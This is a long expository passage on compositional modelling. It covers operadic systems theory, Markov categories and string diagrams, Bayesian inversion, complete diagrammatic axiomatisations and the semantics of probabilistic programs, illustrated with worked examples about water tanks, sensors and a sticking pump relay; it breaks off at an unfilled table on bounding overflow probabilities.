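Coarse-graining is a map that merges states. Take two tanks, each with its own pump and users, and let the map m add up their levels. The total changes by the water pumped in minus the water drawn, whatever the individual levels are, so the equation holds and a single large tank can represent the pair. Anything we prove about the total in the large tank is also true of the pair. But if each tank has a capacity of 100 litres, we can't tell from a total of 110 whether one of them is overflowing.

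Some simplifications are not maps, such as sorting the levels of one tank into low (under 20 litres), medium (20 to 80) and high (over 80). With the pump on and nobody drawing water, a level of 30 rises to 36 and stays medium, while a level of 78 rises to 84 and becomes high. Both levels start as medium, so no update rule on the three bands can reproduce both steps. The coarse model would have to be nondeterministic to allow either outcome.

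A history of a system is also a map. Take a clock whose state is a number that goes up by one at every step. A map from the clock to the tank assigns a state and an input to each number, and the equation above requires each state to follow from the one before. These maps are therefore exactly the possible histories of the tank. The clock has no meaningful input and its output is a number, so the maps connect systems with different interfaces.

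According to Libkind and Myers, earlier approaches could not fully handle such maps. An ordinary algebra over an operad assigns each interface a set of systems, with no maps between the systems. Baez and others later replaced the sets with categories, which added maps, but only between systems with the same interface. Work from the 1990s that treated systems as arrows in a category had the same restriction. Kenny Courser's 2020 thesis removed this restriction, but its approach requires every system to have a left and a right interface, and it no longer treats the pattern of connection as a separate object.

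### The double operadic theory of systems

The ARIA-funded framework of Libkind and Myers keeps the pattern separate and allows maps that change the interface. It has interfaces, interactions and systems, with maps between things of each kind. An interaction, such as a wiring diagram or a lens, turns a system with one interface into a system with another. To join several systems, one places them side by side to form a single system with a combined interface, then applies an interaction.

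Interfaces and interactions form a double category, a structure with two kinds of arrow. One kind is the interactions and the other is the maps between interfaces. Squares with an interaction on two opposite sides and an interface map on the other two record which maps are compatible with which interactions. The systems form what Libkind and Myers call a module of systems. The name comes from algebra, where numbers act on vectors by multiplying them. Here, interactions act on systems. Write A · w for the system that results from applying the interaction w to the system A. Then

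(A · w) · v ≅ A · (w then v).

The sign ≅ means "the same up to relabelling". When two places merge, the pushout determines the resulting net but not the merged place's name. Baez points out that if we treated all relabelled copies as a single system, we could no longer refer to a particular place in it.

The action also applies to maps. If there is a map from system A to system B, and a compatible map from interaction w to interaction v, then there is a map from A · w to B · v. An engineer who has simplified each component in a compatible way therefore gets a simplification of the whole without constructing it directly. This may be the most useful part of the theory for large models, because checking such a map directly requires working with all the joint states.

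Libkind and Myers give general recipes, which they call doctrines, for building modules of systems. The main ones cover three classes:

| Class | Interface | How systems join | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| port-plugging | a set of ports | glue the exposed parts | Petri nets, stock-and-flow diagrams |
| generalized Moore machines | inputs and outputs | apply a lens | automata, differential equations, Markov decision processes |
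| variable sharing | a set of possible values or histories | keep the histories that agree | Jan Willems's behavioural control theory, classical mechanics |

Variable sharing suits Modelica connections, including two tanks joined directly at the base. Lenses can't represent that connection if each tank takes a flow as input and returns a pressure as output, for the same reason that co-simulation can't.

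The choice of class can change the composed system's behaviour. If we treated the infection and hospital models as sets of histories and kept the pairs that agree on I, the number of infected people would have to satisfy both dI/dt = βSI and dI/dt = −ηI, which is possible only if nobody is infected. Before joining the models this way, the modeller would have to add a variable to each for the people who move between them.

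### Extensions to chance and logic

A random machine's update returns a probability distribution over next states. The simple clock no longer works for such a machine, because a map out of that clock assigns one definite state to each time and so captures only deterministic histories. Lynch, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories*, replaced it with a clock that produces a growing list of random seeds. A map out of this new clock computes the current state from the seeds so far. They proved that such maps correspond exactly to the random histories in which, given everything known up to step n, state n + 1 has the distribution that the machine's update specifies.

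In the theory of Lynch and colleagues, only the components can be random, not the lenses that connect them, so a cable that sometimes loses a message has to be a component with its own box. They found no established definition of a history for nondeterministic machines to compare with their own, and they leave readers to judge whether theirs is useful. Wang (2025) had already proposed a different definition in *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, because of problems with trajectories in earlier versions of the theory. Two cases remain open: machines that mix probability with nondeterminism, and random machines in continuous time.

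In *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations*, Lambert, Myers and Patterson (2026) repair a flaw in Myers's 2021 work, which treated some compositions as exactly associative when they are associative only up to relabelling. They conjecture that their formulation is equivalent to the one Libkind and Myers used.

*Double-functorial representation of regular hyperdoctrines* (2025) builds modules of systems from logic, so that logical statements can also be composed along wiring diagrams. In the seminar talk *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, Nachmany (2026) explored using this to attach certificates to systems. The next steps still included working out certificates for particular Moore machines and showing that each certificate holds exactly when the machine has the property in question. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) studies contracts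 for systems of this kind.

### Which properties survive joining

A compositionality theorem covers one translation at a time. For systems of differential equations, Baez describes a theorem about steady states, in which nothing changes. If we know which exposed amounts and flows are possible in the steady states of each part, we can work out exactly which are possible for the whole. The theorem doesn't establish whether the system ever settles into one of these states.

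Reachability, the question of which states a system can get to, is harder. *Open Petri Nets* (2018) gives a counterexample with five places, which we can read as stages of an illness. A hospital moves patients from A (admitted) to B (sent home), and from C (relapsed) to D (sent home again). A home-care service moves them from B to C, and from D to E (recovered). In the joined net, a patient can go from A to E through B, C and D, entering the hospital twice. We can't find this route by combining what is reachable in each part, because that covers only patients who leave the hospital once and never return. The hospital alone can take patients who start at A only as far as B, and home care alone can bring everyone to E only if they all start at D.

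The theorem for reachability is therefore one-sided. Any state that the combined facts show to be reachable is reachable, but they may miss other reachable states. A safety proof needs the opposite guarantee, that no reachable state is missed. If E stood for an explosion, the calculation would have ruled out an accident that can happen. *Open Petri Nets* conjectures that the result becomes exact if tokens can never re-enter a net they have left.

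If the meaning of a net includes every possible sequence of moves, rather than only where tokens start and finish, joining preserves it exactly. But someone still has to search those sequences for a route to the explosion. Richard Lipton showed in 1976 that deciding reachability in Petri nets takes at least exponential space in the worst case, and an exact rule for joining nets doesn't change that. Similarly, we can write down the differential equations of a joined epidemic model by adding rates, but we still have to solve them to find out how many hospital beds will be needed. According to Baez, as of September 2025 nobody had proved theorems about how open Petri nets with rates change over time, partly because few people had tried.

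## How do string diagrams and Markov categories represent chance?

Most of the components in the previous section return one definite output for each input. A Markov kernel returns a probability distribution over outputs instead. If there are finitely many inputs and outputs, we can write the kernel as a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each output. Suppose the tank's sensor now reports only "low" or "not low", and sometimes gets it wrong:

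| Tank | Sensor reads "low" | Sensor reads "not low" |
|---|---|---|
| low | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| not low | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Each row sums to 1, because the sensor always reports something. A probability distribution is a kernel without an input, so it has a single row. If the tank is low with probability 0.1, that row is (0.1, 0.9).

### Kernels as matrices

To run a kernel f and then a kernel g, we multiply their matrices:

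(f then g)(z | x) = Σ f(y | x) · g(z | y),

where the sum runs over the intermediate values y. For the tank followed by the sensor, this gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135, the probability that the sensor reads "low".

To run two kernels side by side, we multiply their entries:

(f ⊗ g)(y, y′ | x, x′) = f(y | x) · g(y′ | x′).

As *Partializations of Markov categories* (2025) notes, this formula treats the two processes as independent. Any correlation between their outputs must come from their inputs.

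We need two more kernels, copy and discard. Copy turns a value x into the pair (x, x) with certainty. Discard takes any value and returns nothing. Discarding one of two outputs sums the probabilities over that output's values, which statisticians call marginalising.

In a string diagram, each box is a kernel and each wire carries a value. A dot where a wire splits is a copy, and a wire that ends in a dot is a discard. Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński (2025), in *Partial Markov Categories*, calculate what a diagram means by multiplying the entries of all the boxes, then summing over the values of every wire that is neither an input nor an output. Unlike a wiring diagram, a string diagram already contains its components, so it denotes one particular kernel. Stretching the wires or sliding the boxes along them doesn't change that kernel.

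### The axioms

Cho and Jacobs (2017), in *Disintegration and Bayesian Inversion via String Diagrams*, and Fritz (2019), in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels*, turned these operations into a list of axioms. Fritz calls any system that satisfies them a Markov category. The axioms are:

- Processes can run in sequence or side by side, the grouping makes no difference, and wires may cross.
- Swapping two copies of a value changes nothing, and discarding one copy leaves the original. To make three copies, one may copy either of the first two.
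- Copying or discarding a pair is the same as copying or discarding each member.
- Running a process and discarding its output is the same as discarding its input.

For matrices, the last axiom means that every row sums to 1. It also lets a modeller erase any component whose output nobody uses.

The list has no matching axiom for copying. If "f then copy" always equalled "copy, then run f on each copy", no process could be random. Fritz uses this equation to define deterministic processes, which for finite matrices are exactly the processes that involve no chance.

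### Copying is different from sampling twice

The position of the copy in a diagram can change the probabilities a great deal. Here are three ways to get two reports of "low":

| Arrangement | What the diagram copies | Probability that both report "low" |
|---|---|---|
| one tank, one sensor, two displays | the reading | 0.135 |
| one tank, two sensors | the tank's state | 0.08325 |
| two tanks, each with its own sensor | nothing | 0.018225 |

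With two displays, the second report adds no information. With two sensors on one tank, the chance that both report is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.08325. With sensors on two independently drawn tanks, it is 0.135² = 0.018225. An engineer who treated two sensors on the same tank as if they were on separate tanks would underestimate the chance of a double report by a factor of more than four.

Even the figure for two sensors assumes that their errors are independent given the tank's state. If damp weather affects both sensors, the diagram should include a separate wire for the weather that runs into each sensor's box.

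Fritz shows that the axioms hold beyond finite matrices, for kernels between continuous quantities and for linear maps with Gaussian noise. They also hold for processes that return a set of possible outputs without probabilities, like the first version of the tank's sensor. A theorem proved from the axioms alone is true in all of these settings. Fritz proved versions of several classical theorems of statistics this way, and *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) lists later additions, including zero-one laws and de Finetti's theorem.

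### Reading the sensor backwards

An operator sees the reading and wants to know about the tank. To work this out, copy the tank's state and send one copy through the sensor. This gives a joint distribution:

| | Reads "low" | Reads "not low" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| tank low | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| tank not low | 0.045 | 0.855 | 0.9 |
| total | 0.135 | 0.865 | 1 |

A second diagram gives the same table but starts from the reading. Draw the reading with probabilities 0.135 and 0.865, copy it, and send one copy through a kernel that returns the state of the tank. Cho and Jacobs call this kernel the Bayesian inversion of the sensor. To find it, divide each column of the table by its total:

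- if the sensor reads "low", the tank is low with probability 0.09 / 0.135 = 2/3
- if it reads "not low", the tank is low with probability 0.01 / 0.865 ≈ 0.012

Write σ for the distribution of the tank's state, c for the sensor and c† for its inversion. The two diagrams are equal when

σ(x) · c(y | x) = (σ then c)(y) · c†(x | y).

The inversion depends on σ as well as on the sensor. If the tank were low half the time, a "low" reading would mean a 95 percent chance that the tank is low.

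Inversion also respects composition. Suppose the reading travels over a radio link that reverses it one time in ten. The operator then receives "low" with probability 0.135 × 0.9 + 0.865 × 0.1 = 0.208. When that happens, the sensor really did read "low" with probability 0.1215 / 0.208 ≈ 0.584. Running the two inversions in reverse order gives the probability that the tank is low:

0.584 × 2/3 + 0.416 × 0.012 ≈ 0.394.

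Calculating from the whole system at once gives the same answer. Fritz settled an open problem by proving the general result for every Markov category that has inversions and satisfies a condition on causality.

The axioms above don't guarantee that an inversion exists. Fritz lists this guarantee as an extra axiom, the existence of conditionals. It holds for finite sets, Gaussian systems and standard Borel spaces, which include the real numbers, the integers and all finite sets, but fails for kernels between arbitrary measurable spaces. Di Lavore and colleagues require conditionals to call a system a Markov category. Even where inversions exist, they are unique only for observations that can occur. If a sensor never reads "error", the inversion can return any distribution for that reading.

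### Bayesian networks and d-separation

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. *The Logical Essentials of Bayesian Reasoning* (2018) redraws such a network as a string diagram, with symbols for copying and discarding. Each table becomes a box, and a variable that points to several others passes through a copy symbol.

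The diagrams also distinguish between observing a value and setting it. If a technician forces the sensor's output to "low", we replace the sensor's box with one that discards its input and always outputs "low". The probability that the tank is low then stays at 0.1, whereas an ordinary reading of "low" raises it to 2/3. A model of an agent that acts on its surroundings needs both calculations.

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one of them gives us no more information about the other. Their joint distribution can then be drawn as a diagram in which the third variable is sampled and copied, and separate boxes with no other shared input produce the other two. The readings of two sensors on one tank are conditionally independent given its state, although they are strongly correlated when we don't know the state. *Causal models in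 string diagrams* (2023) proves the standard rules for reasoning about conditional independence, known as the semi-graphoid axioms, in diagrammatic form.

Judea Pearl's d-separation criterion finds such independences from the shape of a network, without looking at the numbers. *The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability* (2022) studies it in terms of category theory. On a string diagram, the test works as follows:

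1. Discard every variable except the two in question and the ones we have observed.
2. Erase every box whose outputs all end in discards, and repeat until there are none left.
3. Cut the wires of the observed variables.
4. If the two variables are now in separate pieces, they are independent given the observations.

For the two sensors, cutting the wire for the tank's state separates the readings. In a second example, two independent tanks are each low with probability 0.1, and an alarm sounds if either is low. If nobody observes the alarm, step 2 erases its box and the tanks fall into separate pieces. If someone hears the alarm, its box stays and still joins the tanks after the cut. This matches the probabilities, which make the tanks dependent once the alarm sounds. Tank 1 is then low with probability 0.1 / 0.19 ≈ 0.53, but if we also learn that tank 2 is low, that probability falls back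 to 0.1.

Variables in separate pieces of the diagram are guaranteed to be independent, but connected variables can also be independent if the numbers happen to cancel. *A cubical formalisation of conditional independence, Bayesian conditioning, and Pearl's d-separation soundness* (2026) provides a machine-checked version of this guarantee. It also verifies by machine that finite distributions satisfy the main axioms of a Markov category, including the one about discarding, though its general definition of a Markov category omits three of the laws about copying.

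### Observation and failure

The axiom about discarding prevents a Markov category from expressing a constraint, such as "and the sensor did read low". Imposing the constraint removes the cases where the sensor read something else, so the remaining probabilities sum to less than 1. Di Lavore and colleagues therefore drop the axiom and keep conditionals. They call the result a partial Markov category because its processes can fail to produce an output.

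Some of these categories also have a compare node, which takes two values, passes the value on if they are equal and fails otherwise. If we compare the sensor's reading with "low", the column (0.09, 0.045) remains. Its total, 0.135, is the probability of the observation. Dividing the column by this total normalises it to (2/3, 1/3), as before. Di Lavore and colleagues prove Bayes' theorem for every category with a compare node: observing a definite value gives the same result as applying the inversion to that value, up to a scale factor.

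Their first example is a puzzle about three prisoners, A, B and C. The governor has pardoned one of them at random. A asks the warden who will be executed, and the warden, who knows, answers "B". The warden never lies but won't tell A that A will die. If A has the pardon, the warden picks B or C at random. After the comparison with "B", A's pardon has weight 1/6 and C's has weight 1/3, so A's chance of having the pardon is still 1/3. A reader who expects the answer to be 1/2 may be imagining a warden who always says "B" when A has the pardon. Both cases then have weight 1/3, and A's chance is 1/2. Drawing the diagram requires specifying the warden's box, which makes this assumption explicit.

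Uncertain evidence causes another disagreement. Suppose the display is smudged, and the operator is 80 percent sure that it shows "low". There are two well-known update rules:

- Pearl's rule treats the smudged display as evidence that is four times as likely if the reading is "low". The tank is then low with probability 0.074 / 0.281 ≈ 0.26.
- Jeffrey's rule takes 80 percent as the final probability that the reading is "low". The tank is then low with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 0.012 ≈ 0.54.

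Di Lavore and colleagues prove that the rules agree when the evidence is a definite value. Otherwise the modeller has to decide what the 80 percent means.

Normalising fits badly with composition. Suppose 10% of records show a low tank, and an archive keeps all of these but only half of the others. If we normalise the archive separately for each state of the tank, it looks like a process that keeps everything, so we would calculate that an archived record shows a low tank with probability 0.1. The correct probability is 0.1 / 0.55 ≈ 0.18. Piedeleu, Torres-Ruiz and colleagues discuss two small programs with the same numbers in *A Complete Axiomatisation of Equivalence for Discrete Probabilistic Programming* (2024).

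According to Di Lavore and colleagues, we can safely normalise the first part of a chain before adding the rest, provided that we normalise again at the end. In *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*, Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025) draw normalisation as a shaded box and give rules for manipulating and removing these boxes. They apply the rules to Bayesian networks and counterfactuals.

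With continuous measurements, a compare node can leave nothing to normalise. Suppose the level has a Gaussian distribution with mean 50 and variance 16, and the sensor adds Gaussian noise with variance 4. The probability that the sensor reads exactly 55 is zero, but the inversion still exists and gives the level a Gaussian distribution with mean 54 and variance 3.2. Di Lavore and colleagues therefore build a category that allows comparison only with fixed values and defines the result through conditionals. Stein and Staton had made a similar construction in *Compositional Semantics for Probabilistic Programs with Exact Conditioning* (2021).

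### Rules that prove every true equality

Engineers often want to replace a diagram with a simpler one that means the same. A set of rewriting rules is sound if it proves only true equalities between diagrams, and complete if it proves all of them. If the rules are both sound and complete, a computer can prove any true equality by rewriting diagrams.

Piedeleu and colleagues, most of them at University College London (UCL), found such rules for circuits whose wires carry single bits. The circuits use AND and NOT gates, copying, discarding and biased coins. One rule equates the two orders in which a pair of random bits can be drawn. The sensor calculation is an example. In one order, the first coin has probability 0.1, and its result determines whether the second has probability 0.9 or 0.05. In the other order, the first coin has probability 0.135, and the second has probability 2/3 or 0.012.

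The completeness proof rewrites any circuit into a standard form that is essentially its table of probabilities. Two circuits with the same meaning have the same table, so the rules can turn one into the other by way of this form. Finite sets with more than two elements have to be encoded in bits.

They then added a compare gate. The extended rules can derive John von Neumann's method for getting a fair toss from a biased coin. The method is to toss the coin twice, start again if the results match, and otherwise keep the first result. Heads-tails and tails-heads both have probability p(1 − p), so each accounts for half of the remaining cases.

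The rules with the compare gate are complete only up to an overall scale factor. They treat the weights (0.09, 0.045) and (0.4, 0.2) as equal because both normalise to 2/3 and 1/3. That works for inferring the state of the tank, but it loses the probability of the observation (0.135 in the first case and 0.6 in the second), which is needed to say how often an alarm sounds.

In June 2026, Bonchi and Cioffo closed this gap in *Completeness for Probabilistic Boolean Tapes*, which gives complete rules for the exact probabilities, including failure. They use tape diagrams, which have a second way of placing two processes side by side, where only one of them runs. *Tapes as Stochastic Matrices of String Diagrams* (2026) had already used tapes to simplify the rules for circuits without the compare gate.

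One of Bonchi and Cioffo's rules is an implication rather than an equation: if mixing a with c gives the same result as mixing b with c in the same proportions, then a equals b. Software that only replaces equals with equals can't apply such a rule directly, because it first has to find a suitable c.

Completeness guarantees that a proof exists, but the proof may be very long. The standard form that Piedeleu and colleagues use has an entry for every combination of inputs, so a circuit with 30 input bits needs more than a billion entries.

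### Distances between processes

A model rarely matches a real system exactly, so measuring how far apart two processes are is often more useful than testing whether they are equal. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The distance between two kernels is the largest such distance over all inputs. If a model is within δ of the real process, its probability of harm differs from the real probability by at most δ.

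*Quantitative Monoidal Algebra* (Lobbia, Różowski and colleagues, 2024) replaces equations between diagrams with statements that two diagrams are at most ε apart. It gives complete rules for the total variation distance between finite kernels, so any true bound has a proof. Placing two matrices side by side in this system means that one process or the other runs, as with tapes, so the result doesn't cover processes that run at the same time.

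When processes run in sequence, their error bounds add. Suppose a model assumes that two radio links never lose a message, but each loses one in ten. Each link is 0.1 away from its model, and the pair is 0.19 away. Lobbia and colleagues show that the larger of the two errors is not a valid bound, so the rule has to use their sum, here 0.2.

Sums of this kind are a problem for long forecasts. If a model of the tank is off by at most 0.0001 for each one-minute step, the bound is 0.144 after a day. After a week it exceeds 1, the largest possible distance between two distributions, so it is no longer informative. To get a useful bound over a year, an engineer would have to prove another property of the system, such as that errors shrink over time.

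A behavioural distance compares processes by everything they may do as they run, rather than by a single output. *A Diagrammatic Axiomatisation of Behavioural Distance of Nondeterministic Processes* (2026) gives complete diagrammatic rules for processes that make choices without probabilities, and describes this as a necessary first step towards such rules for probabilistic ones. Complete rules for probabilistic processes exist in older notations, but not in string diagrams.

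ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme helped to fund the work of Di Lavore, Bonchi, Lobbia and their colleagues.

### Time, state spaces and the cost of computing

The axioms of a Markov category don't specify how long a process takes. Fritz treats a process in time as an infinite sequence, which suits a tank that changes once a minute. For continuous time, the modeller can supply a kernel for every duration. If a pump fails at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, it survives t years with probability e^(−0.1t), and the kernels for two years and three years compose to the kernel for five. But the axioms don't include rates of change, so they can't be used to derive kernels from a differential equation with random noise.

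Continuous quantities such as levels and temperatures have an exact semantics and Bayesian inversions, as the Gaussian example shows, but the complete rules above cover only finite kernels. *Approaching the Continuous from the Discrete* (2025) builds some continuous processes as limits of discrete ones, and calls this a first step towards diagrammatic methods for continuous probability. All of these probabilistic models also need a definite number for every probability, which engineers often don't have.

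The meaning of a diagram is a sum over all values of its internal wires. With 50 binary wires, the sum has 2⁵⁰ terms, about a million billion, but grouping them well can avoid most of the computation. *Variable Elimination as Rewriting in a Linear Lambda Calculus* (2025) gives a small example whose full table has 2⁶ = 64 entries. If we sum out the variables in a good order, no intermediate table has more than 16 entries, whereas the reverse order needs one with 32.

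How much computation can be saved depends on the shape of the diagram. *Fixed-parameter tractable inference for discrete probabilistic programs, via string diagram algebraisation* (2026) measures this shape by treewidth, which is small for diagrams that resemble a chain or a tree and large for densely connected ones. Its algorithm finds a good way to cut a diagram into steps, in time that grows linearly with the diagram's size but exponentially with its treewidth. A thousand tanks in a row are therefore manageable, but a few dozen that all affect one another may not be. Existing software, including the Python toolkit DisCoPy, doesn't look for the cuts that require the least computation.

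Computing the parts separately can also lose these savings. *Bayesian Networks and Proof-Nets* (2026), which aims to combine compositional reasoning with efficient inference, notes that efficient compositionality is "less immediate". When exact calculation is too slow, statisticians often use random sampling instead. A standard method is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk designed to visit each state, in the long run, as often as the target distribution specifies. *A categorical account of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2026) describes the algorithm using Markov categories.

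## What can be proved about the answers of a probabilistic program?

A probabilistic program is ordinary code with two extra commands. One draws a random value from a distribution. The other, called conditioning, records an observation and discards or gives less weight to the runs that don't match it. Stan and Pyro are two widely used languages for writing such programs. String diagrams can express both commands, but a diagram has a fixed number of boxes and wires, while a program can loop until something happens, with no limit on how many random values it draws.

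### A stuck pump in ten lines

Suppose the relay that switches the tank's pump sometimes sticks, and the pump then adds 6 litres a minute until the relay releases. Each minute, a sound relay releases with probability 0.5 and a worn one with probability 0.25. One relay in ten is worn. The tank holds 100 litres, starts half full, and nobody draws water. Afterwards, a mark on the wall shows that the level passed 70 litres. How likely is it that the tank overflowed?

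```
worn = sample(bernoulli(0.1))
release = 0.25 if worn else 0.5
level = 50
stuck = True
while stuck:
    level = level + 6
    if sample(bernoulli(release)):
        stuck = False
observe(level > 70)
return level > 100
```

The tank overflows if the relay sticks for at least nine minutes, which has probability 0.9 × 0.5⁸ + 0.1 × 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.0135. The level passes 70 if the relay sticks for at least four minutes, which has probability 0.9 × 0.5³ + 0.1 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.1547. Every run that overflows also passes 70, so the answer is 0.0135 / 0.1547 ≈ 0.087, where the divisor 0.1547 is called the normalising constant. The mark on the wall raises the chance of an overflow from 1.4 to 8.7 percent, partly because it makes a worn relay more likely.

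A Bayesian network has a fixed list of variables, but this program draws one value for the relay and one for each minute, so one run may draw two values and another run thirty. Programs can also call themselves, or use one random value to decide which others to draw. People have used these features for random grammars, evolutionary trees and physics simulations.

### Giving every program a meaning

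When the data are continuous, the `observe` command has to weight runs rather than discard them, because almost no run matches a measurement exactly. *Probabilistic Programs as Measures* (Staton, 2020) gives an example with buses, which come on average ten times an hour on weekdays and three times an hour at weekends. Someone who has forgotten what day it is sees a gap of 15 minutes between buses. The probability density of that gap is 0.82 on a weekday and 1.42 at a weekend, and the program multiplies each run's weight by the corresponding density. This raises the probability that it is the weekend from 2/7 (about 0.29) to about 0.41.

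A weight can be greater than 1, so the weights of all runs need not add up to 1 and can even add up to infinity. In another of Staton's examples, long runs become less likely at exactly the rate their weights grow, so every duration is equally likely and no probability distribution fits. Such a fragment has no answer of its own, but it can be useful in a larger program that reweights it.

The meaning of a fragment is therefore a kernel that returns weights instead of probabilities. To run t and then u, we integrate over the value x that t passes on:

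⟦let x = t in u⟧(A) = ∫ ⟦u⟧(x, A) ⟦t⟧(dx),

where A is a set of possible results. This is the matrix multiplication of the previous section with an integral in place of the sum.

If we allow every kernel of this kind, the order of two unrelated lines can change a program's answer. For example, a program might draw r uniformly between 0 and 1, draw s with a command that gives each real number a weight of 1, and check whether r = s. If it draws r first, exactly one s matches, so the total weight of a match is 1. If it draws s first, r has probability 0 of equaling s, so the total weight is 0.

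In 2017 Staton proposed s-finite kernels as a remedy. A kernel is finite if a single number bounds its total weight for all inputs, and s-finite if it is a sum of countably many finite kernels. Sampling, weighting and running in sequence all produce s-finite kernels. Every program in Staton's language therefore has a meaning, and no program can define the troublesome command. Unrelated lines can also be swapped without changing a program's meaning, so inference software can reorder a program to make it faster. *On S-Finite Measures and Kernels* (Vákár and Ong, 2018) extended several standard theorems about densities and conditioning to these kernels, and *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026) uses them in its proofs.

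A program can still give a wrong answer when it conditions on an exact observation. In a puzzle that Staton discusses, American grades run from 0 to 4 and Indian grades from 0 to 10. The top 1 percent of students in each country get the maximum, and all other grades are distributed uniformly over the range. A student who is equally likely to come from either country has a grade of exactly 4. The student must be American, because an Indian student has zero probability of getting exactly 4. But a program that uses the usual weights gives America 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.2575 and India 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, which leaves a 28 percent chance that the student is Indian. The program is wrong because it adds a probability to a density. A gauge that sticks at its highest reading would cause the same error.

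To avoid it, the densities for all branches of the program have to be defined with respect to one common base measure. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) constructs such a measure for programs whose paths may differ, and derives explicit formulas that samplers can use. The base measure is sigma-finite, because the weaker condition of s-finiteness isn't enough.

### Functions as random values

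Staton's language leaves out functions as values, though many probabilistic programs use them. *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that fits a line to five points. The program draws a slope and an intercept, builds the function f(x) = slope · x + intercept, compares f with the data and returns f. The answer is a probability distribution over functions.

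Standard probability theory has no general space for answers that are functions. It assigns probabilities only to certain sets, called measurable sets. Robert Aumann proved that, whichever sets of functions from real numbers to real numbers we choose to call measurable, applying a function to a number is not a measurable operation. A program that draws a random function and then uses it would therefore have no meaning in this theory.

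Heunen and colleagues start from random variables instead of sets. Their quasi-Borel space is a set X with a collection of permitted functions from the real numbers to X. Each permitted function is a way to turn a random real number into a random element of X. The collection has to satisfy three conditions:

- It contains every constant function.
- If α is permitted and f is a measurable function on the real numbers, then "f then α" is permitted.
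- If we cut the real line into countably many measurable pieces and use a permitted function on each, the combined function is permitted.

The functions from one quasi-Borel space to another also form a quasi-Borel space, and applying a function to a value causes no difficulty. Ordinary quantities such as levels and temperatures behave as before. *Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (2020) notes that probability over standard Borel spaces is the same in quasi-Borel spaces as in measure theory. According to *NeSyCat* (2026), quasi-Borel spaces have become the preferred foundation for languages with functions as values.

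These results prove that a program has one correct answer. Computing it is a separate problem, and the methods in everyday use mostly estimate it.

### Estimates from sampling

The simplest method is to run the program many times, throw away the runs that fail the observation, and count the outcomes of the rest. Of 10,000 runs of the tank program, about 1,550 pass 70 litres, and about 135 of those overflow.

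As with the thousand Modelica runs earlier, independent runs give only a statistical bound on the failure rate. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the rate could be as high as about 0.0003 at 95 percent confidence, because (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 5 percent. A bound of one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. Conditioning loosens the bound, because only the runs that match the observation count. If 1,550 of the 10,000 runs remain and none fails, the bound is about 0.002.

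When few runs fit the data, statisticians usually use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a class of methods that includes Metropolis–Hastings. Successive samples resemble each other, so the calculation above no longer applies. The samples approach the right distribution in the long run, but *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) points out that we don't know how long that takes. Variational inference instead searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the answer, but the family may not contain a close one.

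### Exact answers for discrete programs

Programs that draw only discrete values can sometimes have exact answers. *Scaling Exact Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs* (Holtzen, Van den Broeck and Millstein, 2020) presents Dice, a language built for this purpose. One of its examples is a chain of three coins. The first shows heads with probability 0.1. The second shows heads with probability 0.2 if the first did and 0.3 otherwise, and the third with probability 0.4 if the second did and 0.5 otherwise. Finding the probability that the last coin shows heads by listing every path takes four products, and the number doubles with each added coin.

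Dice avoids the doubling by grouping the terms, as one can when evaluating a string diagram. It computes 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.48 and 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.47, and then 0.1 × 0.48 + 0.9 × 0.47 = 0.471. Dice finds these groupings by compiling the program into the same kind of logical diagram that let model checkers handle more than 10²⁰ states. It compiles each function once and reuses the result at every call.

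Holtzen and colleagues proved that Dice's compilation rules preserve a program's meaning. Their largest test was Munin, a Bayesian network with about 810,000 parameters, whose program has more than 10¹⁶²² possible execution paths. Dice found the distribution of one variable in 1.9 seconds and the distributions of all the variables in 67 minutes. PSI, an earlier exact solver, had not finished the one-variable task after two hours. Exact inference for Dice programs is PSPACE-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all of them.

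Dice allows no recursion, and its loops must have a fixed number of iterations. To run the tank program in Dice, an engineer would have to cap the loop, which can change the answer. With a cap of eight minutes, the level never exceeds 98 litres, so the program reports that an overflow is impossible. Beutner and colleagues found such caps in published examples for PSI. In one, the reported distribution has a spike at 10, the value of the cap.

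Probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM and Storm, need no cap as long as the system has finitely many states. For the tank, we can merge all levels above 100 into a single state, "overflowed", which leaves about twenty states. Write r(L) for the probability that the tank eventually overflows if it has a worn relay that is still stuck at level L. Then r(98) = 1, because the next minute brings the level to 104, and for lower levels

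r(L) = 0.75 · r(L + 6).

Solving these equations gives r(50) = 0.75⁸, the figure we used before. If a system can return to earlier states, its equations are simultaneous, and the checker solves those too. The checker usually solves them approximately unless the user asks for exact arithmetic, so a proof about long-run risk also needs a certificate that the error is small.

The number of states limits this method, as it does for other model checkers. Some programs also have no finite version that gives the same answer to the question being asked. For example, if we asked for the average number of minutes until the relay releases, we could not merge the long runs into one state.

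### Bounds that enclose the answer

For programs with infinitely many states, a tool can still prove that the answer lies between two numbers. In the tank program, we can follow the loop for a fixed number of minutes and add up the probability of the runs still going. We get the lower bound by assuming that all of these runs will pass the observation without overflowing, and the upper bound by assuming that they will all overflow.

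| Minutes followed | Probability that the loop is still running | Lower bound on overflow | Upper bound on overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
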